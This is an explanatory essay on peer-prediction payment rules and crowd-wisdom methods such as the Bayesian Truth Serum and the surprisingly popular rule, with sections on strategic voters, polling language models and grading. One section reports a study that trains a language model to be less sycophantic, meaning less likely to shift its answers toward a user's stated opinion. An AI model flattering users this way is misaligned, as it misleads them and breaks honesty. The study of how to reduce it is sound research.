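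Under output agreement with a cut-off of 0.10, a user at 0.11 thinks a peer has only a 48% chance of being above the cut-off, and so says "dissatisfied". As such users switch, the effective cut-off rises, giving those just above it the same reason to switch, until everyone says "dissatisfied". Similarly, a cut-off below zero falls until everyone says "satisfied". Only a cut-off of exactly zero, the median, is an equilibrium, and any error, however small, starts the cut-off moving away from it.

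The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum prevents this collapse, but its cut-off drifts too. Suppose the centre wants only the most satisfied 24% of users to say "satisfied", which requires a cut-off of 1. A user exactly at the cut-off expects 34% of the others to say "satisfied" but expects their predictions to average only 29%. Because this user expects the answer to be more common than predicted, users somewhat below the cut-off also do better by giving it. The best response is to say "satisfied" above a cut-off of 0.38. As users adjust, the cut-off moves towards zero, where half of them say "satisfied". Unanimity is still an equilibrium, but after any departure from it the cut-off moves back to the median.

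Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule moves the cut-off to the same point without collecting predictions, and does so faster, with a best response of 0.27 to a cut-off of 1. (The paper describes the robust serum as faster in its main text but proves the opposite in its appendix.) In this model, collecting predictions slows the drift but gives the centre no control over where it ends, so a teacher who wanted to fail only the weakest essays would end up failing half the class.

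The centre has more cut-offs to choose from when experiences fall into distinct clusters. With three well-separated clusters, the robust serum has a stable cut-off in each of the two gaps. Frongillo and colleagues also suggest asking for finer answers than the centre needs. With four grades, and a version of Correlated Agreement that counts neighbouring grades as matches, the cut-offs in this example settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The centre can then use any of the three as the boundary between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", including one that only about 30% of users exceed.

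The model assumes that people revise their answers repeatedly as they see how others respond, and nobody has tested it on real respondents. In a single survey, the drift would have little time to develop, but users near the cut-off would have a reason to misreport from the start.

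## What is lost when no predictions are collected?

Predictions help the centre interpret the answers it has paid for, although a tally, a set of similar questions or a bet can often set the payments just as well. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses predictions to find the right answer to a factual question when most people get it wrong.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people think it is because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, but the minority who know this are outvoted. In figures Prelec presented in 2019, 67% of respondents said yes, but the average prediction was that 77% would. For a similar question about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes and the average prediction was 59%.

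In both cases, the right answer was more common than people predicted. The surprisingly popular rule chooses that answer, whether or not it has a majority. The rule works on the Philadelphia question because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect almost everyone to agree with them.

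### Why confidence is not enough

Asking people how sure they are and giving more weight to confident answers doesn't help with the Philadelphia question, because both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with infinitely many ideal respondents. They illustrate this with idealised versions of the two questions.

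| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" under the common prior | 58% | 33% |
| Share who would say yes if "yes" were right | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would say yes if "no" were right | 67% | 17% |
| Share who actually say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
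| Right answer | no | yes |

A centre that collects only votes and confidence can't tell these questions apart, although they have different answers. The predictions separate them.

The proof that the rule works is short when there are two possible answers. An answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong, because evidence for it is then more common. Respondents don't know which case they are in, so each predicts a weighted average of the answer's vote shares in the two cases. The right answer's actual share is the higher of the two, and only a respondent who is certain it is right would predict that share. The right answer therefore gets more votes than predicted, unless everyone votes for it. Like Prelec's original theorem, this result assumes an infinite group with a common prior.

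In the product example, the rule and the majority both identify the quality correctly. If a bad product satisfied 60% of its users instead of 40%, most users would be satisfied whether the product was good or bad, so the majority would no longer indicate its quality. The average prediction would be 85% for a good product and 81% for a bad one, so a bad product could still be identified because its 60% would fall short of the prediction.

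With more than two answers, several can be more common than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues multiply each answer's share by a factor calculated from what each answer's voters predict for the other answers. In the product example, the factor is 1 + 0.60/0.15 = 5 for "dissatisfied" and 1 + 0.15/0.60 = 1.25 for "satisfied". By Bayes' rule, these factors equal 1/0.20 and 1/0.80, so the method divides each answer's share by its share under the prior. The right answer gets the highest result if each answer's voters give that answer a higher probability of being right than other respondents do.

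A centre with many similar products could estimate the 0.80 from a tally and make the same comparison without predictions. This would be harder with state capitals. Prelec classes the question about New York as easy and the one about Philadelphia as hard, so a tally across all states would be a poor guide to what people expect for either. Predictions have the advantage of applying to a single question.

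### How well the rule works with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items. They asked three groups about state capitals and a fourth about general knowledge. Dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students judged whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though the last difference was not statistically significant.

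The benefit depended heavily on the questions. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals, where every question was about the state's largest city and so invited the Philadelphia mistake. They fell by only 14% for general knowledge questions, which Mechanical Turk workers answered. The workers' average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. When people predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer, so careless predictions do little harm but remove the rule's advantage.

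The art study shows a subtler problem with voting, which counts shared background knowledge once for every voter. Expensive works are rare, so someone who doesn't recognise a painting can reasonably guess that it is cheap. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

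Small tests can easily miss such benefits. In simulations where individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, the rule was almost always right in large groups. But only about 40% of the simulated studies with 30 respondents and 50 questions showed a statistically significant advantage.

The rule finds the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, but that evidence may be misleading. The rule also depends on the common prior, and the centre often cannot check the result. Prelec applied the method to a survey of about 2,000 philosophers and calculated an "odds ratio on truth" of 2.56 for objectivists over subjectivists and 1.29 for non-physicalists over physicalists. These figures mean little unless philosophers from rival schools began with the same beliefs and differ only in their evidence, which seems unlikely.

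### Voters who want to win

People who care about a decision may use their predictions to influence it. *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* (Riley, 2015) gives the example of a debate between Harvard students and a team of prison inmates. Suppose three judges are biased towards the inmates. Each judge favours Harvard with probability 0.40 if Harvard is better, and favours the inmates with probability 0.90 if the inmates are better. A majority vote then picks the better team 97% of the time when the inmates are better, but only 35% of the time when Harvard is better.

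Now suppose Harvard wins if its support exceeds the judges' average prediction. Judges who favour Harvard expect 34% of the others to agree, and judges who favour the inmates expect 22% to favour Harvard, so one vote out of three is enough for Harvard. If the teams are equally likely to be better, the better team wins about three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds under majority rule.

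However, a judge who wants Harvard to win can lower the share of votes it needs by predicting that nobody else will support it, and a judge who wants the inmates to win can raise that share by predicting that everybody else will support Harvard. If all the judges do this, the average prediction for Harvard equals the share of judges who oppose it. Harvard then wins only with a majority, as it would in a majority vote without predictions.

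Riley proves that this problem is general. A rule always agrees with the majority if it uses no lottery, treats both options and all voters alike, and gives voters no reason to misreport. The proof uses a fairly demanding standard for the last condition and assumes that each voter thinks somebody else might disagree. Rules with lotteries can make some use of predictions, but in a numerical search Riley found none more accurate than majority rule.

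The results are better if some voters are honest. Riley proposes a rule that combines an option's support with the median prediction, which a few extreme predictions can't shift far. When half the voters are honest and half are strategic, the rule makes 25% to 50% fewer mistakes than majority rule. When everyone is strategic, it does as well as majority rule.

Riley's rules involve no payments. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the Bayesian Truth Serum to discourage dishonest predictions on controversial topics. This could work for voters who care more about the payment than about the decision, but Prelec's theorem doesn't cover the others.

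### Polling language models

Language models can also share a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy.

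Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, found that the surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote under these conditions, which seem ideal for it. They simulated four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on questions with two answers. The majority was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9%.

In one example, two models are always right and two others guess at random. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two perfect models always agree, so their agreement is unsurprising and the rule discounts it. The guessers agree only half the time, so their agreement is more surprising and the rule selects their wrong answer.

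Ai and colleagues therefore reverse the rule. They compare the votes with the predictions the models would have made if they had given different answers. In the simulation, the inverse rule was right 90.5% of the time. With four real models, it beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points on three sets of questions. It helped little with shared mistakes. On 13,886 exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, the majority was right 17% of the time and the inverse rule 19%. Giving more weight to models that seemed more accurate raised this to 25%.

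Ai and colleagues think the original rule fails because language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds. But their method also gives the rule little information about predictions, because they didn't ask the models for any. Instead, they estimated predictions from how often the models agreed across many questions, after shuffling the order of the possible answers. These estimates show how often two models agree in general, but not whether most models would expect a "yes" about Philadelphia. The result is therefore a reason for caution about inferring predictions from other answers, but provides little evidence about predictions that models make themselves.

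*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) used predictions from three models that marked student work. The original rule needs a large panel, so the study instead averaged the predicted marks and chose the most likely one. This method selects the mark the models predicted, rather than one that was more common than they predicted. The study treats the result as exploratory.

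### Training a model with and without predictions

A centre that drops predictions might also lose some of respondents' incentive to be honest. The most direct comparison so far comes from *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, August 2026). They trained a three-billion-parameter language model to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to adapt its answers to the user's opinions.

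The training used 800 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion. The model wrote 64 responses to each question, a payment rule scored them, and training made the higher-scoring responses more likely. Each response contained an answer and a prediction under the Bayesian Truth Serum, but only an answer under the Peer Truth Serum, for which the researchers kept a tally of the model's earlier answers to each question.

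They then asked the model 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. Before training, the answer changed 23% of the time, and the model was right 80% of the time when the question included the user's opinion. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Uses predictions | Answers that changed | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
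| Bayesian Truth Serum | yes | −19 | +13 |
| Peer Truth Serum | no | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | yes | +11 | −13 |
| Robust version with a fixed total payment | yes | 0 | −5 |
| Information score alone | yes | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score alone | yes | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | no | −18 | +17 |

After training with the Bayesian Truth Serum, the model changed only 4% of its answers. The Peer Truth Serum did about as well, since the difference between 19 and 15 points is four questions. When the test prompt also asked for a prediction, the Peer Truth Serum did better, with a fall of 24 points compared with 19. Its training run also processed 17% less text, 46.2 million tokens compared with 55.6 million.

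The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum collects predictions and has the strongest guarantee for small groups, but neither version produced a significant improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that a rule has to give higher rewards for rarer answers, as the two successful rules do, so that a response that resists the user can score higher than the many that give in. The robust rule's scores may instead be too noisy, because they depend on one reference and one peer rather than all 64 responses, although the Peer Truth Serum also rewards matching a peer and it succeeded.

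The Peer Truth Serum succeeded without predictions, but the model answered the same questions repeatedly, which let the researchers build a separate tally for each question. A pollster who asks each person once has no such history, so this success doesn't show that a centre can always do without predictions.

### What each half of the serum contributed

The researchers also trained the model on each half of the Bayesian Truth Serum separately. Training on the information score alone led to the collapse described earlier, because nothing kept the predictions accurate. In the original serum, predictions are therefore useful only if the centre also rewards their accuracy.

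The prediction score alone worked almost as well as the full serum, which is harder to explain. This score doesn't depend on the respondent's answer, so in theory it gives no reason to choose one answer over another. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two untested explanations. The instructions told the model that it would earn more for answers that were more common than expected, which may have discouraged it from agreeing with the user. Responses with the majority answer may also tend to contain better predictions.

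The product example shows how the second explanation could work. If the product is good, satisfied users have a prediction score of −0.011 and dissatisfied users −0.226. A person paid by this score would have no reason to lie about being dissatisfied. But training strengthens or weakens a whole response, so rewarding the better prediction also strengthens the answer that comes with it. If this is what happened, the result is evidence about training methods, not about how people respond to payments.

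The experiment has other limits. The researchers ran each setting once, and all the questions had two possible answers. They asked the model to predict how many people would answer "true", but scored this against the model's own 64 responses without checking how well those stand in for people's answers. When they tried the serum on four other small models, only one changed its answers significantly less often, and they had to choose that model's stopping point by hand. But in conversations where users pushed back repeatedly, all five models held their position longer, and the increase was significant for three of them.

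The serum is also an inefficient way to train a model when correct answers are available. Training on examples with correct answers reduced changed answers by 23 points and used about one eightieth as much computing. The serum would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs, because it rewards the model for reporting what it believes.

### Telling good respondents from bad ones

Even if a payment rule makes honesty the best choice on average, each person's payment may depend only weakly on how well they answered. Burrell and Schoenebeck use the term measurement integrity for how well a rule's payments reflect the quality of people's reports. Measurement integrity matters when payments are grades, because an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not a fair substitute for a B.

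One study compared rules that use answers to several tasks and no predictions, first on simulated students and then on real peer grades from four semesters. Most of these rules shared the weakness of the Peer Truth Serum's payments, and the rules that measured quality best were the easiest for dishonest graders to exploit. A rule's theoretical guarantees only roughly predicted how well it withstood such graders.

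Some rules improved in both respects when Burrell and Schoenebeck added a statistical model of how grades depend on the quality of the work and the grader. The centre can therefore compensate for scarce data with assumptions about graders, at least in a familiar setting such as a course. The comparison included only rules that don't use predictions, so it doesn't show whether collecting predictions would have worked better.

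The Bayesian Truth Serum's ranking of respondents on a single question also depends partly on luck. An honest user who happens to have a bad experience with a good product ranks below every satisfied user.

Prelec's 2019 presentation includes some evidence that the scores can still identify unreliable answers. Before a US election, Olsson, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked about 4,500 people how likely they were to vote for each party, and how they expected their state and their friends to vote. After the election, they asked people how they had voted. The stated intentions of the lowest-scoring fifth were a poor guide to the votes they later reported. A pollster could give these people less weight before knowing how anyone voted, though Prelec warns that weighting the answers too aggressively overshoots the true result.
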